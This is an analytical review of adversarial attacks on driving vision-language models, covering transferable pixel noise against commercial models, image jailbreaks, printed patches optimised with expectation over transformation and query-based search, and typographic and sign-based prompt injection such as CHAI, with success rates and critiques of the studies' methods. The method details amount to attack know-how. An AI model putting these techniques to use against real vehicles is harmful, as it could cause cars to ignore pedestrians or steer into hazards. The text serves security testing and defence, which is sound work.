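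The second stage added nothing on Dolphins with BDD100K and changed the result for only eight scenes in nuScenes. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that specialised training for driving makes a model more robust, but under CAD, Dolphins lost more of its score than any other model except GPT-4o. Dolphins may simply write more formulaic descriptions, which share many words whatever the video shows. Comparing its descriptions of different clean videos would test this.

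### Standard attacks on commercial models

The most recent models in these two studies were open ones with a few billion parameters. In a study that the machine learning conference ICML lists for 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released by April 2026. They deliberately used only old techniques. Like Zini and colleagues' targeted attack, theirs moves the image's encoding towards that of a target, which can be an image or a text, but it runs PGD on several public CLIP encoders at once. With *f* for each encoder in the group, it maximises

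Σ cos(*f*(*x* + δ), *f*(target)),

within a budget that is usually 8/255. Noise that works on several encoders at once is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

In one test, the researchers altered eight photographs of real historical events, using the text "fake news" as the target, and asked each model five times whether the photographs were authentic. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures, using each of the other nine people in turn as the target, and asked who the person was.

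| Model | Calls a real event fake | Fails to name the right person | Names the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for events, 3.1 Pro for people) | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declined | declined |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declined | declined |

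The middle column may overstate the attack's effect, because some models may fail to recognise a few of the unaltered photographs too, and the table gives no rates for those. The last column is stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to name one particular wrong celebrity by accident. At 4/255, the attacks almost never produced the chosen name, but at 16/255 they succeeded in 56% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

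The noise also survives some ordinary processing. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of an altered image still misled reverse image search. They concede that the noise is sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution images. They also showed three of the models an altered portrait next to the original. The models mistook the two for different people, but could identify the manipulated one when asked.

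Prominent text made the attack harder. For pictures of medicine boxes, the researchers raised the perturbation limit to 32/255, but the models still sometimes read out the original text. A street sign would probably be harder to disguise than a pedestrian, who usually carries no readable words.

The study contains no driving scenes, and a model that mistakes one celebrity for another still reports a person. To check for omissions, a tester could use an image of the same street with the pedestrian edited out as the target. That may not work well for a distant pedestrian, because the two images would already have almost the same encoding. The selective attack ADVEDM-R is better evidence of omissions, since it removed the chosen object from more than half of the descriptions by three older commercial models.

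### Why image jailbreaks rarely transferred

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, ICLR 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers tested more than 40 open VLMs with jailbreak images, each optimised to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the others.

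Attacks transferred to some extent between nearly identical models. When models started from the same components and differed only in extra training data, an image made on one of them raised the others' scores for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. The effect faded as a model went through more training. Attacking eight very similar models together produced strong transfer to a ninth, except when the ninth was the one model with an extra first stage of training, in which only the connector between the encoder and the language model was trained.

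The goals of the two studies may explain much of the difference. Misleading visual tokens are enough to make a model name the wrong person, since it can otherwise answer normally. A jailbreak is harder because one image has to make the model comply with many harmful requests that it would usually refuse. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which misrecognition transferred more reliably than jailbreaks, because it acts on visual features that different models share.

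The surrogates also differed. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the loss through complete VLMs, so their images could exploit peculiarities of one model's connector or language model, while Zhang and colleagues used only encoders. The exception in the ICLR study fits this explanation, because the encoder was the same and only the training of the later parts differed. Even with a shared encoder, an attack may not transfer if it depends on those later parts.

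Neither study separates the effect of the goal from that of the surrogate. An experiment could separate them by using the same surrogates and hidden models for both goals. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and that a more sophisticated method might have worked. Making a model overlook a pedestrian is closer to misrecognition than to jailbreaking, since it doesn't require the model to break a rule. The jailbreak results are therefore weak evidence that a car's model is safe.

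### Attacks made for conventional networks

The other contrary result comes from *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, a 2025 study led by researchers at Clemson University. The study tested shadows on traffic signs, road patches meant to mislead lane-keeping, and camouflage patterns on vehicles. These attacks reduced the performance of conventional networks by 33% to 46%, and that of VLMs trained for the same tasks by less than 8% on average.

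In one comparison, a conventional classifier's accuracy dropped from 94.9% on clean images to 55.8% on attacked ones, while two VLMs that had been given extra training, NVILA and Qwen-VL, classified 98.0% and 82.9% of the attacked images correctly. Before that training, NVILA recognised only 31% of traffic signs and none of the other five VLMs recognised more than 14%, so the findings don't apply to general models without it.

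The conventional networks in effect served as dissimilar surrogates, and the attacks' failure to transfer suggests that the VLMs don't share the weaknesses these attacks exploit. That is useful if a car runs both, because an attack prepared for the conventional detector may not fool the VLM. The result is much weaker evidence that the VLMs would resist an attacker who uses a public CLIP encoder as the surrogate.

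### What to conclude from a transfer test

A failed transfer shows only that one attack, made on one surrogate, didn't work. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ADvLM noise made on another model barely changed LLaVA's score (45.0, compared with 45.5 on clean images), but CAD lowered it to 36.9 with the same budget. The choice of surrogate can make a similar difference. Of the five surrogates used to run CAD on Dolphins, CLIP lowered the score by 10.2 points and VLMo by only 3.4, so a test with VLMo alone would have found a third of the effect found with CLIP.

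If the attack fails on the hidden model, the tester should first check that the noise works on the surrogate. If it doesn't, the hidden model hasn't really been tested. The tester should then try several surrogates, including at least one encoder from each family the vendor might use, first separately and then all together. If the noise hides the pedestrian in none of 100 independent frames, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3%. That limit applies only to the same attack on similar frames, and noise made with a better surrogate could succeed far more often.

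A successful transfer is much stronger evidence, because it shows that someone without access to the model can cause the error. If the adversarial noise hides the pedestrian in 20 of 100 frames, and random noise of equal strength hides nobody in those frames, the model has a weakness that an outsider can exploit. The 20% rate probably understates the danger, since an attacker may have a better surrogate or more time. These conclusions hold only if the test counts missed people and not just changed descriptions.

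Hosted models can change without notice, so the tester should record the date, the model version and the surrogates used. The tester should also keep the altered images and, if the vendor later claims to have fixed the problem, run them again as a quick first check. A pass is weak evidence of a repair, because a small change to the model can stop the old noise from working while new noise still succeeds.

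## Testing with printed patterns in the street

An attacker at the roadside can't alter the images inside a passing car, but can change what its camera captures by putting an adversarial patch on a poster or screen. The patch can be as bright as the attacker likes, because people expect advertisements to be noticeable. But the attacker no longer controls the pixel values that reach the model, which makes the attack harder.

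A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and sunlight, shade and the camera's exposure then change the printed colours again. The pattern also changes size in the image as the car moves. In a 1920-pixel-wide image from a 90-degree camera, a panel one metre wide covers about 32 pixels at 30 metres and 96 pixels at ten. If the software squeezes the image to 336×336 pixels, the panel covers only about 6 pixels at 30 metres and 17 at ten. Fine detail blurs together at that size, so a pattern that depends on it will fail until the car is very close.

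### One pattern for many views

Attackers usually deal with these changes through expectation over transformation (EoT). The software simulates many views of the patch, each with a random change *T*, such as a shift in position or dimmer light. It then searches for the pattern δ that minimises the average loss,

mean of *L*( *f*( *T*(*x*, δ) ) ) over many random *T*,

where *x* is the street scene, *f* gives the model's answer and *L* falls as that answer gets closer to the attacker's goal.

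Suppose one pattern hides a pedestrian in 95% of attempts from one distance but only 5% from each of four others, while a second pattern succeeds in 60% of attempts from all five. The first averages 23% and the second 60%, so expectation over transformation (EoT) favours the second, even though the first has a higher success rate at its best distance.

EoT prepares a patch only for the changes that the software simulates. In their March 2026 comparison of three driving models, Fernandez and colleagues slightly varied the patch's position, brightness and contrast, but not its rotation or sharpness. They also limited its colours to the normal range of digital images and say this guarantees compatibility with printers, but printers can't produce all of those colours.

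### Searching without gradients

Fernandez and colleagues treated the models as black boxes, so they couldn't calculate how each dot of the patch affected the answer. They estimated the effect with natural evolution strategies, a search method that needs only queries. The software generates a small random change and tests the patch with that change added and with it subtracted. If the loss is 0.62 when the change is added and 0.58 when it is subtracted, subtracting is better, and the gap of 0.04 determines how much weight the change gets. The software combines the results for many random changes into one step, then repeats the process from the new patch.

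This requires a score for answers written in ordinary sentences. The researchers used CLIP's text encoder *e* to compare each answer with the one they wanted:

*L* = 1 − cos( *e*(answer), *e*(wanted answer) ).

A partly successful answer scored better than a complete failure, so the search could build on it. The target answer combined an unsafe action with a false reason for it, so the search rewarded leaving out the pedestrian only indirectly.

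The researchers counted each candidate patch once per scenario step to reach their figure of about 6,000 queries per patch. If they showed the model several simulated views of each candidate, as they describe, the true number was several times higher.

### Three models at a simulated crosswalk

Fernandez and colleagues chose three driving models, from more than 20, that use only cameras and have public code. The language model in Dolphins uses cross-attention to draw on the encoder's vectors while it processes the text. OmniDrive converts the vectors with a small projector. LeapVAD first identifies critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, and then decides what to do.

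In the main test, a car in the CARLA simulator approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch is on a roadside advertising panel. The table gives the share of frames in which the model's description contained a pedestrian-related word, and the share in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

| Model | Pedestrian reported, no patch | Pedestrian reported, patch | Detection drop | Unsafe action, patch |
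|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% | 21.2% | 71.1 points | 73.1% |
| OmniDrive | 89.7% | 34.8% | 54.9 points | 71.8% |
| LeapVAD | 94.6% | 48.2% | 46.4 points | 68.4% |

Without the patch, the models recommended an unsafe action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. If the frames with and without the patch correspond, the patch made Dolphins miss the pedestrian in at least 77% of the frames where it would otherwise have reported one. The minimum is 61% for OmniDrive and 49% for LeapVAD.

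Under attack, LeapVAD reported the pedestrian more than twice as often as Dolphins did. But its rate of unsafe recommendations was less than five percentage points lower, so reporting the pedestrian more often did little to make its recommendations safer.

The gap between description and action was larger in a second scenario. The patch was on a billboard beside a highway, and the researchers tried to make the models turn right, towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the turn in 75.6% to 81.7% of frames but still mentioned a barrier in 47.9% to 58.3%. If both rates cover the same frames, each of the three models recommended the turn and mentioned a barrier in at least 27% of frames, and OmniDrive and LeapVAD did so in at least 33%. A test that checked only the descriptions would have missed many of these wrong recommendations.

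At the crosswalk, the patch worked best between 10 and 25 metres, where it succeeded against OmniDrive in 82% to 91% of frames. Against Dolphins, success peaked at 88.9% at 15 metres and fell at shorter distances. Success rates against LeapVAD were 8 to 16 percentage points lower than against the other models, and dropped to between 45% and 62.5% at 3 to 7.5 metres. Fernandez and colleagues explain that a nearby pedestrian fills more of the image and is harder to hide. Each distance may have had very few frames, since 88.9% equals 8 successes in 9 frames and 62.5% equals 5 in 8.

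The failures also persisted across frames. The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations in a trial averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scenario. OmniDrive had the shortest average, 6.2 frames at the crosswalk. Frames were half a second apart, so that run spans 2.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels about 22 metres. On a dry road, the car could stop within about 13 metres even with a one-second reaction time, so a run this long can cover the whole stretch in which braking would have helped. It would also outlast a filter that waits for three to five matching frames.

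### Moving a patch to another model

In April 2026, Fernandez and colleagues published a follow-up in which they made a separate patch for each model and tested it on the other two. The crosswalk results below are the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
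| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The researchers report transfer rates of 0.73 to 0.91 at the crosswalk. A transfer rate is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. OmniDrive's patch had the lowest transfer rate, 0.73, on Dolphins. It succeeded in 84.4% of frames on OmniDrive and about 62% on Dolphins. LeapVAD's patch had the highest, 0.91, also on Dolphins. But it succeeded in only 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD, so its success rate on Dolphins was 65%, just 3.5 points higher than that of OmniDrive's patch.

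One of the published transfer rates appears to be wrong. LeapVAD's patch succeeded in 72.1% of frames on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a transfer rate of 1.01, but the paper lists 0.85. The researchers seem to have divided by 84.4%, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch, instead. The highway results contain the same error.

The correction raises the average crosswalk transfer rate only from 0.815 to 0.84, but it moves OmniDrive from the lowest average of the three models to the highest. Fernandez and colleagues rate Dolphins the most exposed to patches made for other models, with an average of 0.82, and OmniDrive the least, with 0.81. They attribute OmniDrive's "partial isolation" to its different vision encoder. After the correction, OmniDrive's average is 0.89. In absolute terms, the models are almost equally exposed, because patches made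 for other models succeeded in 63% to 65% of frames on each.

The researchers also made a single patch for all three models, and it succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of frames. Its average success rate was only about one percentage point higher than that of patches made for one model and tested on another, so optimising for all three at once gained little. Combining the predictions of several models made the attacks less successful, but the researchers still report success rates of 58% to 64%.

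These transfer rates are based on recommended actions, so they don't measure how often a patch made for one model makes another omit the pedestrian.

### Inconsistencies between the two studies

The two studies used the same simulator, kinds of scene and search method, but the models' results changed considerably. OmniDrive's crosswalk rate rose from 71.8% in March to 84.4% in April. On the highway, the order of the models reversed.

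| Model, highway scenario | March 2026 | April 2026, patch made for that model |
|---|---|---|
| LeapVAD | 81.7% | 73.9% |
| Dolphins | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| OmniDrive | 75.6% | 85.7% |

The March paper names only Dolphins as the model queried during the search, so the researchers may have used Dolphins' patch on all three models. But such transfer wouldn't explain the March figures for OmniDrive and LeapVAD, because in April, Dolphins' patch reached only 61.7% on OmniDrive and 65.4% on LeapVAD on the highway. Chance alone may explain the difference, since each search starts from random noise and can end with a stronger or weaker patch. A tester comparing models should make several patches for each model and report the spread of results.

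The explanations based on the models' designs are weak. Fernandez and colleagues say OmniDrive's projector limits how far the patch's influence spreads, but they also say it makes OmniDrive highly vulnerable at every distance. The three models differ in their encoders, language models, training, output formats and the way they connect vision with language, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one part. Isolating the connector's effect would require versions of one model that differ only in the connector. The follow-up attributes 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the vision encoder but doesn't explain the calculation.

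Some of the March distance results also conflict. The paper reports that the attack fails at less than 5 metres and beyond 30 metres, yet it gives LeapVAD a success rate of at least 45% from 3 metres. On the highway, LeapVAD's average run was 7.8 frames. At 85 km/h, the car covers almost 12 metres between frames, so the run spans about 80 metres, the entire distance over which the patch is visible. This contradicts the 30-metre limit unless the limit applies only to the crosswalk or the car slowed down a great deal.

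The patch's small size in the image is another reason for caution. Ten metres from the crosswalk, the panel covers 5% to 7% of the image's width. At 15 metres, where the attack on Dolphins peaked, a square panel would cover the area of only one or two of the 576 visual tokens after the image is squeezed to the encoder's 336×336 pixels. The encoder can spread the influence of such a small pattern, but an effect this strong needs independent confirmation.

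The word search used to measure detection probably made the drop in detection look smaller than it was. It counted "crossing" as a mention of a pedestrian, but the word can also refer to a road marking. This could produce a false detection only when the description didn't otherwise mention a person, and such descriptions were more common under attack. Nobody can calculate the size of the error without the descriptions.

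### Separating the pattern from the panel

Neither study describes a comparison with an ordinary advertisement, so some of the drop could come from the panel itself.

Work on conventional detectors shows that the missing control can be simple. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a person from a slowly approaching car. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when the sheet carried the adversarial pattern. The car, camera and person were the same both times, so holding a sheet of paper can't by itself explain the failure.

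*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* included a similar control in its tests on Dolphins. The attack covers the whole surface of a simulated car with a pattern. A renderer draws the car from different distances and directions, and the software adjusts the pattern to make the car's encoding as different as possible from the encoding of the same car in normal paint. The loss compares vectors in the encoder and projector and doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the attacker doesn't need to know the question.

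The researchers compared the optimised pattern with a random one on the same car.

| Measure | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, planning | 0% | 78% |
| Attack success, prediction | 0% | 56% |
| Attack success, perception | 0% | 28% |
| Average word overlap with the original answer (1 = identical) | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The random pattern never caused an error that counted as a success, so the optimisation mattered. But it did reduce the word overlap from 1 to 0.60, about two-thirds as much as the optimised pattern, which reduced it to 0.41. An ordinary poster might therefore have changed the wording considerably in the crosswalk tests too, where Fernandez and colleagues took a change in wording as evidence that the patch had corrupted the model's understanding of the whole scene. They found that descriptions with and without the patch shared few four-word sequences,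 with scores of 0.18 to 0.26 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The camouflage attack succeeded least often in perception, the category closest to missing a person, and the results don't include a separate count of people. The success rate fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10 metres. It also fell as the camera looked down less steeply, and the shallowest angle tested was 22.5 degrees. A dashboard camera looks almost straight ahead, so the attack may work less well on a real road. The researchers had full access to Dolphins and acknowledge that the attack still works mainly with that access. They didn't paint or wrap a real car.

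### From a digital patch to a printed one

In the March paper, Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems, but they also call for tests on a closed course. By contrast, Yan and Hu (2026) write in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that existing physical attacks on conventional pedestrian detectors are poorly suited to complex real-world variation.

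*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, directly compares digital and printed versions of a patch attack. Like the faint-noise attacks on commercial models, the attack uses several public CLIP encoders as surrogates to make the image's encoding resemble that of a target image. But it changes only about 1% of the image, and it optimises the patch's position and shape as well as its content.

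Guo and colleagues showed 12 models altered photographs from a driving dataset, trying to get each model to name a stop sign as the main influence on the car's next decision, although there was no stop sign in the scene. The success rate ranged from 10.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% for GPT-4o, which also judged whether the attacks had succeeded. On the original photographs, the rate was 0% for every model.

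Although the paper's title refers to autonomous driving systems, all 12 models were general-purpose. Guo and colleagues left out Dolphins and DriveLM because they considered both too closely fitted to particular datasets. That is reasonable for a broad comparison, but the results don't show how well the attack works on models built for driving. An invented stop sign is also a different kind of error from a missed pedestrian. It could make a car brake for no reason, which is dangerous if another car is following closely.

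The extended version, *PhysPatch* (2025), reports a trial in ten real scenes on residential and ordinary roads. The researchers printed the patches, photographed them in place and tested four models on the photographs. For the printed version, they added penalties for hard-to-print colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also simulated a wider range of views than Fernandez and colleagues did, including rotation and changes in size.

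| Model | Digital patch, successes in 10 scenes | Printed patch, successes in 10 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 |
| All four | 15 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Printing roughly halved the number of successes. An older attack in the same trial, FOA-Attack, fell from eight successes to two. The numbers are too small for a precise estimate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and the 40 results aren't independent because all four models saw the same ten scenes. Still, given the drop, testers shouldn't assume that a digital success rate will hold in the street. A control with an ordinary poster matters less here than in tests for missed pedestrians, because a random advertisement is unlikely to make a model report a stop sign.

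The trial used photographs, and no vehicle drove past the patches. Neither this trial nor Wang and colleagues' runs with small robot vehicles tested whether a printed pattern can make a driving VLM miss a person.

A closed-course test could measure this with a pedestrian dummy and two panels of the same size, one with the optimised pattern and one with an ordinary advertisement. The tester would switch between the panels in random order and record the model's description and recommended action on every approach, with a safety driver or independent brake in control of the car. If the model reported the dummy throughout 18 of 20 approaches with the advertisement but only 10 of 20 with the pattern, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should then repeat the test in different light and at other crossings, because results from one crossing are weak evidence of what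 would happen on another street.

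## Testing with words placed in the scene

A typographic attack misleads the model with ordinary readable words, in the kind of lettering that sign makers choose because it stays readable in poor light and from a distance. A printed pattern, by contrast, can fail when its colours shift or its fine detail blurs. The typographic attack needs no gradients or special printing, and a passer-by may not realise that the sign is meant to mislead a model.

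### Why words can outweigh the picture

Vision encoders such as CLIP's learn by matching photographs with their captions. A photograph of a shop or a bottle often contains words that also appear in its caption, so reading them makes the match easier. A wrong word on an object can therefore shift the object's encoding towards that word, even if the object looks nothing like what the word names. *Dyslexify*, a 2025 study of defences for CLIP, attributes this vulnerability to the encoder's reliance on text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces it to components of the encoder that carry a disproportionate share of the information about written words.

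The language model may add a second weakness, according to Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*. During training, it learns to predict each token from everything before it,

*P*( *x*(*t*) | *v*(1), …, *v*(*m*), *x*(1), …, *x*(*t* − 1) ),

where the *v* are visual tokens and the *x* are text tokens. Nothing in this formula makes words from a roadside sign less trustworthy than words from the operator's question. If the sign closely matches the question, the model may take its answer from the sign instead of the rest of the picture. This is a plausible explanation, but the experiments measure only how well the attack works and don't isolate the cause.

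The words on a sign can mislead a model in two ways. A false label misdescribes something in the scene, such as an occupied crossing labelled as empty, and mainly affects the model's description. In an example from *SceneTAP* (2024), added text made a model report a green traffic light as red. A false command tells the model what to do, so it can affect the model's action directly without necessarily changing what it reports about the scene. Security researchers call this prompt injection, because the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Since the two affect the model differently, a tester should try both.

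Either kind of sign must still be legible after the software resizes the image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested four models on 1,000 harmful requests rendered as images of text. Requests in letters 6 pixels high almost never worked, and heavy blur or noise reduced success by 34% to 96%. The study tested attempts to get around safety rules, not road scenes, but the size limit matters for cars too, because letters 20 pixels high in a 1920×1080 frame shrink to about 6 pixels when the software resizes the frame to 336×336. A model that ignores a distant sign may be unable to read it, so a version with higher resolution could be easier to mislead.

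### False answers painted into driving scenes

Chung and colleagues ran an early test of typographic attacks on driving questions. They gave a language model a question about a scene and the correct answer, and had it write a wrong answer of at most ten words. The rules for the wrong answer depended on the kind of question. If the question asked for a count, for example, the model had to change the number but keep the noun. Software then painted the text into the image, either on the background or on an object such as a vehicle. Some versions combined false answers to several questions, and some added words that presented the text as the answer to give.

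The counting questions came from a set of 100 images made with the CARLA simulator. The set also covered recognition of cars, people, motorcycles, traffic lights and road signals. The table gives the share of counting answers that stayed exactly the same under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Model | One false answer | Several false answers | Several, with added directives |
|---|---|---|---|
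| Qwen-VL | 40.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Imp | 48.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| VILA | 46.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA | 39.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |

On these questions, the directives weakened the attack for all four models, although Chung and colleagues present them as a way to strengthen it. The directives did help in a broader test that included recognising objects, where they reduced matching answers from 7–16% to 5–12%. Longer answers about real traffic scenes were harder to change, and 32–52% of answers on LingoQA still matched.

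These figures don't measure how often a model misses people. A model that counts seven pedestrians instead of five gives a wrong answer but still reports people, and the results don't separate people from vehicles. Of the six sample answers in the instructions for generating the attack, two invent pedestrians and only one denies that someone is on the road. To test for missed people, a tester would have to choose text that denies the person is there.

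The study also compares its attack with faint noise generated using other models. It rates the text as far stealthier because the altered image scores 0.95 for structural similarity, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for the noise. But a sign changes only a small part of the image, so it scores well even if everybody can see it. The attack depends on people not finding the sign suspicious, which the score doesn't measure.

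The text was also added digitally. Chung and colleagues call their more realistic examples "toy experiments" and acknowledge that the attack could be much less consistent in real traffic.

### CHAI's search for words and appearance

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) went further in *CHAI* by searching for signs that would make a model choose a particular action. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. The attacker can't change the operator's prompt or alter the camera feed, but can show the camera a sign. The attacker also knows the prompt and can query the target model beforehand, which is a much stronger position than that of a passer-by who writes a sign without this access.

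With *p* for the prompt, *I*(*i*) for one of several images of the scene and π for the sign's properties, CHAI looks for the sign that maximises

Σ 1[ *f*( *p*, *g*(*I*(*i*), π) ) = *y*(*i*) ],

where *g* adds the sign to the image, *f* gives the model's answer and *y*(*i*) is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Optimising for several images at once favours a sign that works from different viewpoints.

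A language model first proposes short phrases, with the results of earlier attempts as feedback, until it has a list of ten candidates. The software then tries random combinations of these phrases and sign colours, keeps the most successful and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. The paper's introduction also mentions font, size and placement, but the researchers limited the main search to wording and colour to reduce the number of queries. One sign failed in its original colours but succeeded with the same words in different colours.

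Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on three tasks. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing, another drone had to find a particular police car, and a driving system had to choose its next action. The driving system, DriveLM, used a general model, either GPT-4o or the open model InternVL2.5-8B, to answer DriveLM's series of questions. The results therefore don't apply to the specially trained DriveLM model that earlier researchers attacked with noise.

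UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives the best-known results, with success rates of 81.8% in driving, 68.1% in drone landing and 95.5% in aerial tracking. The paper's later results table, which the table below uses, has the same driving figure but gives 72.8% for landing and 92.0% for tracking with GPT-4o. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The last column covers images that weren't part of the search.

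| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

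InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in 29.4% of cases even without a sign, so CHAI added only about 25 percentage points, compared with 76 for GPT-4o. On new images, InternVL chose that action in 33.1% of cases without a sign, and CHAI added 18 points. InternVL, the weaker model, seems more resistant partly because its driving decisions were already poor.

The three tasks also mix labels with commands. In the published tracking example, a sign falsely labels an ordinary car as the police car, and in the landing example, a sign falsely describes the roof. The sign in the driving example contains a command. The high tracking rate is therefore mainly evidence about false labels, and a tester shouldn't combine it with the driving rate into a single score for prompt injection.

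Signs tailored to one landing image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% on new ones. The signs optimised for several images succeeded about 71% of the time on new ones, which better indicates what an attacker could do without knowing exactly where the camera will be. Burbano and colleagues repeated the landing test in a simulator that fed each decision back into the drone's flight. When there was no sign, the drone always chose the safe roof, but adding one made it choose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

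Simulated rain didn't reliably stop the attack. Against GPT-4o, the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 80% in tracking and stayed about the same in landing. Against InternVL, it rose by about ten points in both tasks, but the study gives no figures for rain without a sign, so the rain itself may have caused some of the wrong choices.

The researchers also tried an ordinary adversarial patch, without words, in the landing test with another open model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in only 10% of cases, even though the attacker had full access to the model. The patches in Fernandez and colleagues' crosswalk tests were smaller and succeeded far more often. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast is another reason for an independent repeat of the crosswalk tests.

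### Printed signs and a small robot car

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robot vehicle with a front camera in a university corridor. They printed the optimised signs, placed them on another robot vehicle or nearby, and varied the lighting and positions. GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 87.8% of cases with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with one nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%.

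These rates come from photographs taken with the robot's camera, so they measure decisions, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz also reports that the signs overrode the robot's navigation while it drove by itself. The researchers made sure no people were present, so the robot trial didn't test whether the system would drive at a pedestrian.

For the comparison runs, the researchers removed the sign and its support, so they had no control sign with harmless wording. Some of the pictured signs failed, which suggests that the exact design mattered, but a few examples can't show how often an ordinary sign would change the decision.

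*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on a different attack, PPIA, which doesn't require knowing the user's question. Its signs succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated trials across several tasks and models. High success rates are therefore not unique to CHAI's search method or to attackers who know the prompt.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL designed for step-by-step reasoning. The tests included false directions to exits and misleading text about stairs. Vulnerability varied widely between models and tasks, and the models with stronger reasoning were not consistently more robust.

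### When the model reports the pedestrian and turns anyway

In one of CHAI's driving examples, GPT-4o recommended stopping while people crossed the road. With the sign in view, it recommended a turn that would have taken the car through them, and said the turn followed the traffic signals. Burbano and colleagues report that the model still identified the pedestrians, other vehicles and signals when answering DriveLM's earlier questions. In the robot test, GPT-4o also mentioned the vehicle ahead and the danger of a collision in its explanation, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign.

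The model in the first example would pass a test that only checks whether it reports the pedestrian. Suppose a tester has 200 frames with a pedestrian, and the model reports the pedestrian in 184 frames with a harmless sign and in 181 with a false command. Detection falls by only 1.5 percentage points. But if the model recommends a safe action in 180 frames with the harmless sign and only 38 with the command, unsafe recommendations rise by 71 percentage points. In at least 143 of the frames with the command, the model both reports the pedestrian and recommends an unsafe action.

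Fernandez and colleagues found a milder version of this failure with patches. A separate rule that blocks any path through a reported pedestrian could prevent the harm in these 143 frames.

*CHAI* doesn't give the share of successful attacks in which the model still mentioned the people. Its examples show that this failure can happen, but not that it is typical, and some of the other attacks may also have changed the model's description. A tester can measure the share for a particular system by recording both the description and the recommended action for each frame. Both should come from the same run, because a separate question about pedestrians may draw the model's attention to them and change the action it recommends.

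### Removing the words

The simplest defence is to find text in the image and cover it. Chung and colleagues suggest removing all text that isn't essential, but this requires a way to tell which text is essential. Stop signs, road closure signs and handwritten warnings about fallen cables all contain words that a car may need.

A sign with the same words, directing a car to turn right, may lead it around a roadblock or over a cliff, so a model can't handle both cases by always obeying signs or always ignoring them. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*.

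They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both helpful and misleading text. The models often read the text correctly but used it in their decisions at rates below 10%. Models with stronger spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading text than helpful text. The low rates don't contradict CHAI, which also found that plain signs often failed before the search improved them. A test with one improvised sign can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

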